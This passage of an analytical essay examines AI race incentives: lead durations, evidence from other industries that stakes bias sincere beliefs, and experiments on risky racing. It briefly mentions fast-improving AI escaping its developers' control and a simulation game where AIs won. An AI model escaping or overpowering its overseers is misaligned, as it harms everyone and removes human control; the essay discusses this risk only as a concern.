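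A leader also has to stay ahead of open-weight models. Anyone can download these models' weights, the numbers that training produces, and run them without paying the developer. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that in July the Chinese company Moonshot announced an open-weight model, Kimi K3, that ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index. The gap is wider in some fields. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. Britain's AI safety institute had found a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

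Suppose a leader's extra earnings last until a downloadable model catches up. Two reasonable measures of that gap are four months and six and a half months. On the invented scale, the earnings are worth about 33 over four months and about 54 over six and a half. Racing would be worthwhile only with the longer gap, so the choice of measure can reverse the decision.

Rankings are only a rough guide to earnings. Customers may stay with a supplier out of habit, or leave the best model for a cheaper one. Artificial Analysis says in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that its index may not apply directly to every use. Rankings also leave out most unreleased models, so a developer's lead could be longer than they show.

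Short leads are also a problem for people who want to race for the sake of safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who urged America to beat China to AGI, argued that the country could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to make AI safe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that this assumes the American government would want to use its lead for safety and China would not attack first. Even if both assumptions hold, a company seven weeks ahead can spend at most seven weeks on extra safety work before it loses its lead.

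### If AI speeds up AI research

Past leads may be a poor guide to the future if AI starts doing much of the research that improves AI. A small lead could then become a large one. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this shift may already be visible in the work that AI coding agents do for developers.

Suppose one company is two months behind another and follows exactly the same path. The first step forward in capability takes eight months, and each of the next four takes half as long as the one before, because each new model speeds up work on the next. When the leader completes the first step, the follower has done three-quarters of it. Seven and a half months later, the leader has completed five steps and the follower fewer than three. The follower is still two months behind, but its gap in capability has grown from a quarter of a step to more than two steps.

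For this to justify racing, the leader has to use its two months to gain a lasting advantage, such as customers who never leave, and keep the follower from stealing its model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security on which AI companies generally reach level two or three, while only level five would stop the most capable states. Progress also has to keep accelerating. If each advance is harder to find than the last, the follower can keep catching up, since copying usually takes less effort than discovery.

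The leader must also stay in control of AI that is improving faster than its staff can check. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that rapid self-improvement makes a loss of control more likely, and that no company or country wins if its AI escapes. Faster self-improvement therefore raises both the prize and the danger. In the formula for the two-company game, a prize of 300 would make it worth adding up to 37.5 percentage points of danger if the total could somehow stay at 25%. But if the total rose to 60% when both raced, each would have only a 20% chance of winning safely, and joining would be worthwhile only if it added less than 20 points.

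The argument is worth taking seriously, and past leads of seven weeks cannot refute it, because its supporters expect the future to be different. For the same reason, pointing to those leads cannot correct an executive who believes the argument too readily.

### Two rivals who were weaker than they looked

American and British scientists began work on an atomic bomb largely because they feared a German one. Their fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom in December 1938 and Germany still had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists. But in 1942 the German army gave up control of the research after concluding that it would not produce a weapon in time to affect the war, and the German scientists concentrated on building a reactor. The Allies learned this only in late 1944, when an American intelligence team captured papers in Strasbourg showing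 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had feared a German bomb in 1939, left the Manhattan Project at about that time. Almost all his colleagues stayed, and they tested the bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

Money did not cause this misjudgement, and starting the Manhattan Project may still have been right. If Germany alone had built the bomb, it might have won the war, so even a small chance of that justified a large effort. The case is a better warning about continuing a project after the original reason for it has disappeared. By then, the project already had its staff, its factories and a possible use against Japan, and it continued at full speed.

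Interests played a larger part in the "missile gap". After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence forecast that it could have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. The Air Force, which would operate the American missiles built in response, gave higher estimates than the Army and the Navy. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that America was falling behind. By September 1961, American satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, and the official estimate of Soviet launchers fell to between 10 and 25, fewer than the United States had. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had built a larger force than America's.

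Rendall and colleagues see a similar pattern in AI. They compare the technology industry's lobbying over China with past cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in competition exaggerated a foreign threat. An Air Force officer who gave a high missile estimate in 1960 was not necessarily lying. The evidence was consistent with anything from a few dozen missiles to several hundred, so an officer could honestly pick the figure that suited the Air Force.

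AI companies know more about their rivals than the Allies knew about Germany, because they can use one another's products and hire one another's staff. They learn a lot about a rival's latest model this way, but less about its next one. Satellites ended belief in the missile gap by letting analysts count launchers, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. An exaggerated estimate of a rival's AI could therefore last longer.

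The consequences of a mistake also differ. An unnecessary missile wasted money and made the other side more nervous, but it was unlikely to destroy its owner while it sat in its silo. A company that races against an imaginary threat adds to a shared hazard that could destroy it too.

Governments have also underrated their rivals. In July 1949 the US Central Intelligence Agency thought the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. An AI company's fear of its competitors could be justified, and the two false alarms are no reason to assume it isn't.

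### The estimates that are hardest to check

Bias about how long a lead will last is the easiest to detect, because model rankings are public and a company that keeps expecting its models to stay in front for a year will keep seeing them overtaken sooner. The ordinary commercial value of a better model can also be checked against data on customers, prices and revenue. The value of reaching AGI first is much less certain, because it depends on whether AI research will accelerate and whether anyone could turn a lead into lasting power.

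Beliefs about how a rival would respond to restraint are harder to correct. A company that expects its rivals to race whatever it does will race too, and will take their racing as confirmation, although they may be racing in response to the company. To find out, it would have to slow down visibly and wait, which it has reason not to do as long as it holds that belief.

The danger that a company itself adds is probably the hardest factor to see. Amodei has put the chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at 10% to 25%, but that estimate does not measure how much of the risk Anthropic adds or removes. A developer can add danger through its own accidents and by making other developers hurry, and the second effect is easy to overlook. In Gan's model of three developers, one company's decision to slow down cut the risk by 18 points, partly because the other two slowed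 as well. Executives who estimate this danger are also judging their own conduct, which few people do impartially.

Modest errors can make joining the race look worthwhile when it isn't, if they all favour joining. Suppose the prize is really worth 50 and joining adds 9 points of danger, with the total danger still at 25%. Joining would then leave the company 8.25 worse off than staying out. Executives who put the prize at 75 and the added danger at 6 points would instead expect to be about 10 better off. Each estimate is wrong by a factor of 1.5, and on questions this uncertain neither would look unreasonable to a colleague, an investor or a regulator.

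## Whether money changes belief: evidence from other industries

If an AI developer's estimates all err in favour of racing, the bias is hard to detect because nobody knows the true figures. Bias has been easier to study in other industries, where researchers can compare a lawyer's forecast with the verdict, or a mortgage trader's own house purchase with the home's later price. In experiments, they can also randomly assign who benefits from which answer, which provides the benchmark that is missing for AI.

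### Taking sides in a lawsuit

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, based an experiment on a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Pairs of people read the same 27 pages of testimony. One played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they had half an hour to agree on a settlement, with legal fees added every five minutes. If they failed, the motorcyclist was awarded $30,560, the amount a real judge had set on the same evidence. Before bargaining, each person guessed the judge's award. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, notes that a guess within $5,000 of the award earned a $1 bonus, so nobody gained by guessing too high or too low.

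Some pairs learned their roles before they read the testimony. On average, their motorcyclists expected the judge to award about $18,600 more than their drivers did, and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. Other pairs learned their roles only after reading the testimony and guessing the award. Their guesses differed by about $6,900, which must have been chance, since nobody had a side yet, and only 6% failed to settle. Both groups had the same interests when they bargained, but only the first had them while reading.

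The effect may be smaller than this suggests. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment under tighter laboratory control. Participants who learned their roles early again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and statistical analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success, because the results were in the same direction and self-serving weighing of the legal arguments explained the whole difference in settlements.

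It is also uncertain whether money was responsible. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) randomly assigned 391 law students to represent the government, represent the defendant or act as judge in a classroom exercise based on a Supreme Court case about insider trading. Afterwards, more than half of the government's advocates predicted that the government would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of the defendant's advocates. In most of the classes, the students had received their roles no more than 40 minutes earlier. No money depended on the outcome. Preparing one side of a case seems to be enough to bias people's predictions. Spamann avoids the term "motivated reasoning" because the argument was over when the students made their predictions, so they no longer had a motive.

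If that is right, an AI researcher with no shares could become biased by spending a week writing the case for releasing a model, as could a campaigner who spent a week writing the case against it. Taking away employees' shares would not prevent this kind of bias.

People may slant what they say in public while privately holding a more accurate view. Moore tested this in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* by comparing people's public statements with their private judgements, which they were paid to get right. Association with an interested party biased both in much the same way, which suggests that people believed what they were saying.

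Practising lawyers have far more at stake than students, and more experience. Frenkel and Stark (2016), in *Improving Lawyers' Judgment*, describe a study of more than 2,000 Californian cases in which one side refused a settlement offer and went to trial. Plaintiffs did no better at trial than the offer they had refused in 61.2% of cases, and defendants in 24.3%. A lawyer's years of experience made no appreciable difference. But a refusal that turned out badly may have been a reasonable gamble, or the client may have wanted a day in court. The error rate alone is also a poor guide because it ignores the size of the losses. Plaintiffs' mistakes cost them $43,100 on average, and defendants' mistakes cost $1.14 million. Defendants could therefore have been the worse judges even though they were right three times out of four. Similarly, an AI developer could have poor judgement even if it has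 released a dozen models without a disaster.

Listing the weaknesses of one's own side can reduce the bias. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) ran the motorcycle case with 98 business students and asked half the pairs to do this before guessing. The gap between the two sides' guesses fell from $21,783 to $4,676, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. In earlier experiments, telling people about the bias had no effect. They expected their opponents to have it but thought they were immune. Spamann's reminder to answer as "a neutral, sober observer" also had no detectable effect.

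### The houses that mortgage traders bought

House prices in twenty large American cities doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. Banks had fed the boom by packaging home loans into securities and selling them to investors. Many people concluded afterwards that the bankers had known the boom would end badly and had taken their bonuses anyway.

*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) examines bankers' personal home purchases to test whether they believed in the housing boom. Their behaviour at work couldn't show this, because even a trader who foresaw a crash had good reason to keep selling mortgage securities. The bonus came immediately, and the losses would fall on someone else. But that trader had no reason to spend their own money on a second home at the top of the market, whereas a trader who believed in the boom would sell the securities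 and also buy the house.

Cheng and colleagues drew 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of the industry's main conference in 2006 and traced their property deals through public records. They compared the managers with 400 share analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers outside property law. The analysts were the most important comparison group because they worked for similar firms and their pay had also risen, but they had no special knowledge of mortgages.

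The mortgage managers were no quicker to sell before the crash than the analysts or the lawyers, and they bought more. In 2005 they bought about 12 second or more expensive homes for every 100 homeowners in their group, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. After adjustment for age and for how many people already owned several homes, only the difference from the analysts was statistically significant. The managers' purchases and sales over the decade left them worse off than if they had kept the houses they owned in 2000. Those who issued the securities, whom the public most suspected of knowing better, did worse than those who invested in them.

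The managers do not seem to have foreseen the crash and bought houses with borrowed money, planning to default. They borrowed about 80% of the price throughout, much like everybody else, and did not favour states where lenders find it hard to pursue a borrower who defaults. If they had bought because their bonuses had grown, but knew that this income would not last, they should have bought cautiously relative to it. Cheng and colleagues found little sign that they did. The public records cannot show whether some of them bet against housing in other ways.

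The study concerns beliefs about house prices in general. These managers were not subprime borrowers, so we cannot infer from their homes what they thought of the riskiest loans. In emails that later came out in lawsuits, people who packaged such loans called their own products garbage. *Why Housing?* (2012), a post on the blog Credit Slips, blames the bubble on financial firms that exploited what investors could not see, for short-term gain. Both accounts can be true, since a trader could know that a particular bundle of loans was bad, sell it anyway, and sincerely expect house prices to keep rising. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company could know exactly how flawed the new model is and never have seriously doubted that things will turn out well.

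The design provides evidence against the idea that the managers privately doubted the housing market as a whole, but Cheng and colleagues say it cannot show why they were unaware of the bubble. Their pay may have distorted their view. There may also have been a selection effect, if people who already believed in property went to work in mortgages. Or the managers may have made an honest mistake, because perhaps nobody could have identified the bubble from the information available. That would explain why they didn't sell, but it less easily explains why they bought more than the analysts did.

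### Confident entrants, chief executives and shipowners

Many industries attract too many companies or build too much even when nobody has been paid to believe in a boom. The best-known demonstration is Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo's 1999 experiment, in which players decided each round whether to enter a market. According to Collins's *Overconfidence*, the top-ranked entrants, up to a fixed number, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. If the market had room for four and nine people entered, the losses of the last five cancelled out the winnings. A random draw set the ranking in some rounds, and a test of skill, such as a sports quiz, set it in others.

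According to the Innovation Growth Lab, which collects trials of business policy, entrants as a group made an average of $16.87 a round when luck decided the ranking and lost an average of $1.56 when skill did. Since each surplus entrant cost the group $10, about two more people must have entered each round when they were betting on their own ability.

In some sessions the players had volunteered after hearing that skill at trivia would earn money. Entry was even higher in these sessions, and the entrants lost money in most rounds. Collins explains that they seem to have forgotten that the other players had also volunteered because they were good at trivia. They forecast the number of entrants fairly accurately and expected the average entrant to lose money, but they expected to be exceptions themselves.

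The finding has not always been replicated. When other researchers repeated the experiment with both men and women in every session, volunteers entered less often, because the women who volunteered were weaker at the quiz and sensibly stayed out. Critics also point out that entrants in the original experiment made profits when players had not volunteered for a test of skill, which does not suggest general overconfidence. Most people can also have good grounds for thinking themselves better than average. If three in five drivers have never had an accident, those drivers are right to think they are better than average, on the evidence they have.

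The experiment shows what can happen when unusually able people compete and each judges the odds as if the others were ordinary. It does not show that money changes beliefs, because every player faced the same payments. The frontier developers recruit from the same small pool of excellent researchers, so when each believes that it is the careful one, it may be underestimating the others in the same way. Founders in general seem prone to this mistake. In a 1988 survey of 2,994 American entrepreneurs by Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 81% gave their own business at least a 70% chance of success, but only 39% gave a business like theirs the same odds.

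Before Cheng and colleagues studied house purchases, Malmendier and Tate (2005) used a similar method on chief executives in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, which covered 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. A chief executive's job, reputation and savings all depend on one company, so a prudent one reduces that exposure when possible. Malmendier and Tate classed chief executives as overconfident if they kept share options long after it would have paid to cash them in, or habitually bought more of the company's stock. These executives' investment followed the cash their companies had on hand much more closely than other executives' did, above all at companies that would otherwise have had to issue shares. Malmendier and Tate's explanation is that overconfident executives thought the market undervalued their companies, so they spent freely when they had cash and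 were reluctant to issue shares when they had none.

Holding on to options could also reflect inside knowledge of future good news. But Malmendier and Tate found that, on average, the executives gained nothing by waiting rather than putting the money in a broad share index. The pattern still fits AI badly in one respect, because Anthropic and OpenAI have sold investors a great deal of stock, which executives who thought it badly undervalued would hesitate to do.

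Financial executives are also too sure of forecasts that have little to do with their own firm. *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (2022) cites research in which American finance chiefs gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the coming year's stock-market return. The ranges contained the actual return only 33% of the time. They were too narrow whichever way the market moved, so self-interest does not obviously explain the overconfidence. If AI executives have the same habit, a range such as 10% to 25% for the chance of catastrophe is probably too narrow, and the true chance could be higher or lower.

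Shipping shows how confident companies can spoil a good market by ordering too much at once. In *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, Robin Greenwood and Samuel Hanson (2015) studied dry bulk carriers, which transport goods such as coal and grain, from 1976 to 2011. When freight rates were high, owners paid high prices for ships and ordered many new ones, and the returns that followed were reliably poor. Greenwood and Hanson's model attributes the cycle to owners who expect high demand to last and only partly allow for their competitors' orders. Suppose trade has grown enough to employ ten more ships, and ten owners each order two, expecting the others to hold back. Twenty ships are delivered a couple of years later, and freight rates collapse. Greenwood and Hanson estimate that modest errors of this kind are enough to produce very large swings.

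The evidence for what shipowners believed comes from prices and orders, however, and nobody asked the owners what they expected. The comparison with AI is also awkward, because shipowners paid too little attention to their rivals and AI companies are accused of paying too much. It applies better to investment in data centres than to the risk of catastrophe, because a company can watch its rivals' models obsessively and still forget that they are all building capacity for the same customers.

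### Drug companies that test their own products

AI developers run most of the safety tests on their own models, as drug companies do with their medicines. In 2017 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, in which Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers comparing studies funded by manufacturers with other studies. Industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions.

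The usual quality checks did not explain the difference. Industry studies did about as well as the others on most of them, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). A manufacturer can run a trial that passes these checks but compares its drug with a weak rival, or with too low a dose of a good one. It may also leave disappointing results unpublished. Or companies may pay for trials mainly when a drug already looks promising, which would explain the difference without any bias.

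The review measured publications, so it cannot show what the researchers believed. The gap between results and conclusions is suggestive, because researchers on industry studies had seen the data and still described them more favourably than other researchers would have. They may have believed what they wrote, or they may have been writing for the people who paid them. In either case, someone who relies on a company's safety report and checks only that the company ran its tests properly will miss a bias in which tests it chose to run.

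### Evidence that people know better

Some apparent bias disappears when people are paid to be accurate. John Bullock and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, asked Americans factual questions that Democrats and Republicans usually answer differently, such as how the economy had done under a particular president. Small payments for correct answers cut the gap between the parties by more than half. When people were also paid for admitting that they didn't know, the gap shrank by about 80%. Many had evidently been giving answers that favored their party, and had known, or half known, that they were doing so.

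This is hard to reconcile with the motorcycle case, where the two sides disagreed despite a bonus for accuracy. One reason may be that survey respondents can support their party by giving a false answer, while mock litigants gain nothing from a wrong guess, so the bonus had fewer insincere answers to correct. The bonus was also only a dollar. Much of what AI executives say is closer to the survey answers. A chief executive who tells investors that a model is safe has an audience to persuade, and might give a different estimate in private. If so, the public optimism would be salesmanship, and the company might base its decisions on better estimates than the ones it states publicly.

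Over-investment can also benefit the public, even when investors have judged poorly. Many shareholders lost heavily in the British railway mania of the 1840s, but the projects that Parliament authorised between 1844 and 1846 produced more than 6,000 miles of line, and trains still run on much of it. In the late 1990s, American telecoms companies laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed at the time. Several went bankrupt, but the fibre later carried cheap internet traffic.

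The same could happen with AI. If demand disappoints, someone will buy the data centres at a discount. The chips inside will be out of date within years, whereas track and cable lasted for decades, but the power lines and buildings will outlast the chips. However, the railways' good outcome depended on the loss being limited to money, and no one could recover from a catastrophe that harms everyone by buying up what remains.

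### What carries over to AI

The studies of lawyers and mortgage managers moderately support the idea that a stake or a role can change sincere beliefs, and that experience and high stakes do not prevent this. They are weaker evidence on how much of the change money alone causes, because Spamann's classroom study involved no money, and the effect of money on the mortgage managers cannot be separated from selection.

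Three features of AI probably make such errors harder to correct. First, an executive who underrates the risk of catastrophe gets no correction until it happens, whereas a litigator learns the verdict and a shipowner sees freight rates fall. Second, the worst outcome of AI has no precedent, while anyone forecasting house prices in 2005 could have studied earlier crashes. Third, the evidence is complicated. *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found that, in wage-bargaining experiments, extra background information made the two sides' views of a fair outcome more self-serving. A long technical report on a model's behaviour may have a similar effect.

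AI developers' openness about the risk points the other way. AI leaders talk about catastrophe in public, and Anthropic lists it in its prospectus, whereas few of the mortgage managers seem to have considered a general fall in house prices likely. Whether talking about a risk reduces bias depends on what people say. Litigants lost most of their bias when they listed the weaknesses of their own case, but kept it when they were only told that such bias exists. Saying that AI as a whole might destroy humanity is more like being told about bias, because it leaves out the speaker's own company. A document explaining how the company's own next model could cause a disaster, and why its safeguards might fail, is more like listing the weaknesses of one's case. It would help most if the company's leaders wrote it themselves before forming a view on whether to release the model.

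### A house-purchase test for AI staff

The same method could be tried on AI companies, but the obvious private choice to study, selling shares, would reflect employees' beliefs about profits rather than about catastrophe. An employee who sells may doubt that the company will prosper, or may just want to buy a house and spread the risk. One who keeps every share is confident of profits but could still think a catastrophe quite likely, since having sold would make no difference if humanity died out.

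Retirement saving is a poor way to tell pessimists about AI from optimists. Someone who expects a one-in-five chance of dying in an AI catastrophe within a decade has less reason to save for old age, but so does someone who expects AI to make everybody rich. The housing test worked because a crash hurt people who owned more houses, so optimists and pessimists would make opposite choices. An AI test needs a danger that people can survive and can prepare for in ways that leave them better off.

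People can prepare for several of the dangers that AI developers warn about. AI might help someone release an engineered virus, or shut down a power grid or a bank's computers. A person who took this seriously might store food and good masks, keep some money outside the banking system, or buy a house far from any city. Researchers could take names from the published author lists of AI models and search property records for remote homes those people own, as Cheng and colleagues did for second homes. They would need an anonymous survey to find out about smaller preparations.

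The comparison group would have to be engineers of similar age who had grown equally rich at technology companies outside AI, because newly rich people buy country houses whether or not they fear AI. Google staff who work on advertising might serve, since they share an employer with Google's AI researchers. AI staff who call the danger small in public but prepare more than the comparison group are hiding what they think, while those who prepare no more than the group are probably sincere. People who put the danger at 20% and make no preparations would be the most interesting, because their estimate would seem to have little effect on what they do. That could be a sign of distortion, though they might also think preparation wouldn't help or, like most people, never get round to it.

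To learn whether money had changed anyone's beliefs, researchers would have to check whether people stopped preparing after receiving a large grant of shares. Even then, few people buy survival kits. In groups of 400, a rise from 1% to 2% would mean eight buyers instead of four, which could easily be chance. Cheng and colleagues could use groups of that size because buying a second home was common.

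An experiment modelled on the motorcycle case would need fewer people. A company could give its reviewers test results for its own models and its rivals', with the names removed from half the files. Each reviewer would predict whether an outside laboratory would find a serious fault in each model within six months, and would earn a bonus for being right. If reviewers rated their own company's model as safer when they knew whose it was, the difference would measure their bias on a question with a checkable answer. The experiment would cost little, and a company that believes its judgement is sound has no obvious reason to refuse it, though the results would not show whether reviewers are also wrong about extinction.

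## How people behave in experimental races

The litigants and mortgage traders had a stake in the outcome, but they weren't racing anyone. Economists have also set up races in which volunteers compete for modest prizes under rules the experimenters control. When the experimenters state the danger as a number, a reader can work out whether players were foolish to accept it.

### A race for two pounds

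In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), online volunteers played in pairs, each as a company racing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved the company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later one. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

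Only winners could suffer a setback, which cost them everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Someone in the 60% group who won after playing Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing their race earnings.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a person's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to help predict who played Unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group, and their choice of gamble did not significantly predict how they raced.

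The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its members chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, significantly more than the others in a simple comparison. But they played months later than most of the others, and 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference was no longer significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

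### Following the rival

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 people. The clearest was that participants tended to play Unsafe after their rival had. The coefficient in the fullest analysis is 0.607, so among players who had just played Safe and were roughly level in the race, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65% of the time after a rival's Unsafe move. People who opened with Unsafe also played it somewhat more later on.

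The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, has weaker support. When both players had just chosen Safe, those further ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result is barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). But after players had chosen Unsafe themselves, those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

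These findings are exploratory, meaning the researchers decided what to look for after seeing some of the results. If someone tests twenty unrelated patterns and none is real, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% threshold. The effect of the rival's move is much less likely to be a fluke than the effect of position, since its p-value in the fullest analysis is 0.002. But it is smaller in the model that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more prone to Unsafe play throughout. In that model, the odds rise by a factor of only about 1.3, and the result narrowly misses significance. Even a firm pattern would not prove that one player's move caused the next, because both players were reacting to everything that had happened so far in the race.

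### Poor judgement, good strategy or noise

More than half the choices in the 90% group were Unsafe, which looks reckless. The table shows the average points a player earns by making the same choice in every round of an average-length race (nine rounds).

| Maximum risk | Safe, rival Safe | Unsafe, rival Safe | Safe, rival Unsafe | Unsafe, rival Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59.0 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
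| 60% | 59.0 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59.0 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

When the maximum is 10%, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. When it is 60% or 90%, a player does best to match the rival. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% therefore makes the outcome much worse for both players if both choose Unsafe, but it doesn't change which choice is better. A sensible player who reasoned this way would behave the same in the 60% and 90% groups, as participants did.

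Players could also mix their moves, and a little Unsafe play can be worthwhile even at the highest risk. Against a rival who always plays Safe, playing Unsafe once in nine rounds wins the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback. This strategy is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for always playing Safe.

A good strategist in the 90% group, however, would sometimes have lost the race on purpose. Against a rival who always plays Unsafe, a player can choose Safe once and Unsafe from then on. This leaves the player half a step behind, where no setback can happen, and earns 16.6 points instead of 6.8. In Fernández Domingos and Han's model, players copy whichever strategies earn more. If they copy reliably, Unsafe play almost disappears at 90%, because everyone starts Safe and then mirrors the other player.

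Real participants came nowhere near that. The model fits their behaviour best when copying is close to random, so that a player who meets someone earning 50 points more adopts that person's strategy 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Noise probably explains much of this, along with some sensible matching of the rival. Twenty minutes and a £2 prize may not have been enough for people to work out the rest.

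The experiment left little room for distorted beliefs about the danger, because participants knew the formula for the risk and saw their current risk on the screen. They could have misjudged what the other player would do. They reported their expectations in a survey afterwards, but the published analysis does not use the answers.

The setback was also private, hitting only players who won or tied. Someone who was going to lose anyway could play Unsafe without risking the setback, which gave trailing players a reason to do so that has little to do with fear. In the AI race, a catastrophe would hit the losers too, as it does in Gan's model. The players in the experiment also had no investors to satisfy.

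Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure. Their experiment can't show how much that would help, because every participant faced one rival and the same prize. Measuring the effect of competition would require an experiment that varies the number of rivals or the size of the prize.

### A contest in which nobody should gamble

Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) did vary it in *No guts, no glory*, using a game where taking a risk was always a mistake. They gave 192 Norwegian students 100 points each at the start of every round. The students could bet any number of these points on a lottery that had a 20% chance of paying four times the bet and otherwise paid nothing. The student with the most points in each group of four then received 100 kroner, and the other three received nothing.

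A player does best by betting nothing. If the other three gamble, a player who bets nothing wins whenever all of them lose, which happens 51% of the time. If the other three bet nothing, doing the same gives a 25% chance of the prize, while gambling gives only 20%. Because only first place wins a prize, this holds even for players who like risk.

Students bet an average of 17.8 points in pairs and 36.7 in groups of four. Eriksen and Kvaløy told other groups of four how many points each round's winner had finished with, and students in those groups bet an average of 50.5 points, with 93% betting something in the first round. The comparison between pairs and groups is slightly confounded, because betting against cautious opponents hurts a player's chance of winning more in a pair, where it falls from 50% to 20%. The effect of learning the winners' points is harder to attribute to other causes,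 because the students who were told played worse than those who weren't, despite facing the same odds and prizes.

Eriksen and Kvaløy suspected that people associate success with boldness because bold winners come to mind easily, though they did not test this. The news about winners may have strengthened the association, because a winner with 250 points had obviously gambled and the news left out the players whose gambles had failed. Over fifteen rounds, the share of students betting nothing rose from under 10% to about 30% in the most competitive version, but those who kept betting tended to bet more.

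This is the best experimental evidence that rivalry can damage judgement even when nobody gains by being wrong. However, the instructions gave the students the odds of losing a bet, so what they misjudged was how to win. An AI executive could likewise overrate how much speed helps while estimating the risk of catastrophe quite accurately.

Taking more risks under competition can be rational. *Competition and Risk-Taking*, by Gürtler, Struth and Thon, models a tournament in which a risky action improves performance immediately but can lead to a large loss later. Players in this model also have reason to take bigger risks as the number of competitors grows. In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) found that people in a two-player contest mostly took risks when doing so was optimal in theory. The right choice depended on the size of the leader's advantage and on whether the two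 players' gambles tended to succeed or fail together. When gambles succeed or fail together, a player who is behind cannot catch up by making the same gamble as the leader.

### Who speeds up in a patent race

In experiments modelled on patent races, players pay for research in each round until one reaches a target and wins the prize. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found that tied players invested the most, leaders less, and followers the least. This fits their theory, in which a player who falls far enough behind should give up and the leader can then invest less. An earlier experiment by Zizzo (2001), in *Racing with uncertainty*, gave less support to a similar theory, because leaders invested no more than followers who were fairly close behind.

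Neither result suggests that falling behind makes people race harder, as Fernández Domingos and Han propose. The rules may explain the difference. Research in a patent race costs money that the loser never gets back, whereas Unsafe development in the AI game paid more in every round and carried no risk for the loser. For real developers, moving faster both costs money and increases danger, so a company that falls behind could take more risks or drop out, and its choice may depend on its access to capital. Investors could therefore keep a race going by funding companies that fall behind, without changing what anyone believes.

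Kassab and Xie summarise two other experiments that bear on AI. In one, by Aghion and colleagues, stronger competition led companies that were neck and neck to invest more and those behind to invest less. In the other, by Silipo, players could agree to do their research together. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate, but they tended to stop cooperating as they neared the finish. If developers behave the same way, an agreement to pace AI would be easiest to reach between companies of similar strength, and most likely to collapse when they thought AGI was close.

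### Playing at being an AI company

Role-playing exercises resemble the politics of the AI race more closely. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, run over four years. The facilitators say that races are destabilising, that international cooperation is crucial to avoiding catastrophe, and that the interests of companies and nations are hard to align.

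These sessions can reveal moves that a simple model leaves out, but they are weak evidence about how real executives think. They have no comparison group without a race, and the designers' assumptions affect what can happen. In another exercise, the script set in advance which government would be worried. A participant recalls that in one session an unusually cautious and competent American government led an international pause, and humanity won easily. In a second session, China was the cautious government but had less leverage, and the AIs won easily.

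### Telling changed beliefs from changed incentives

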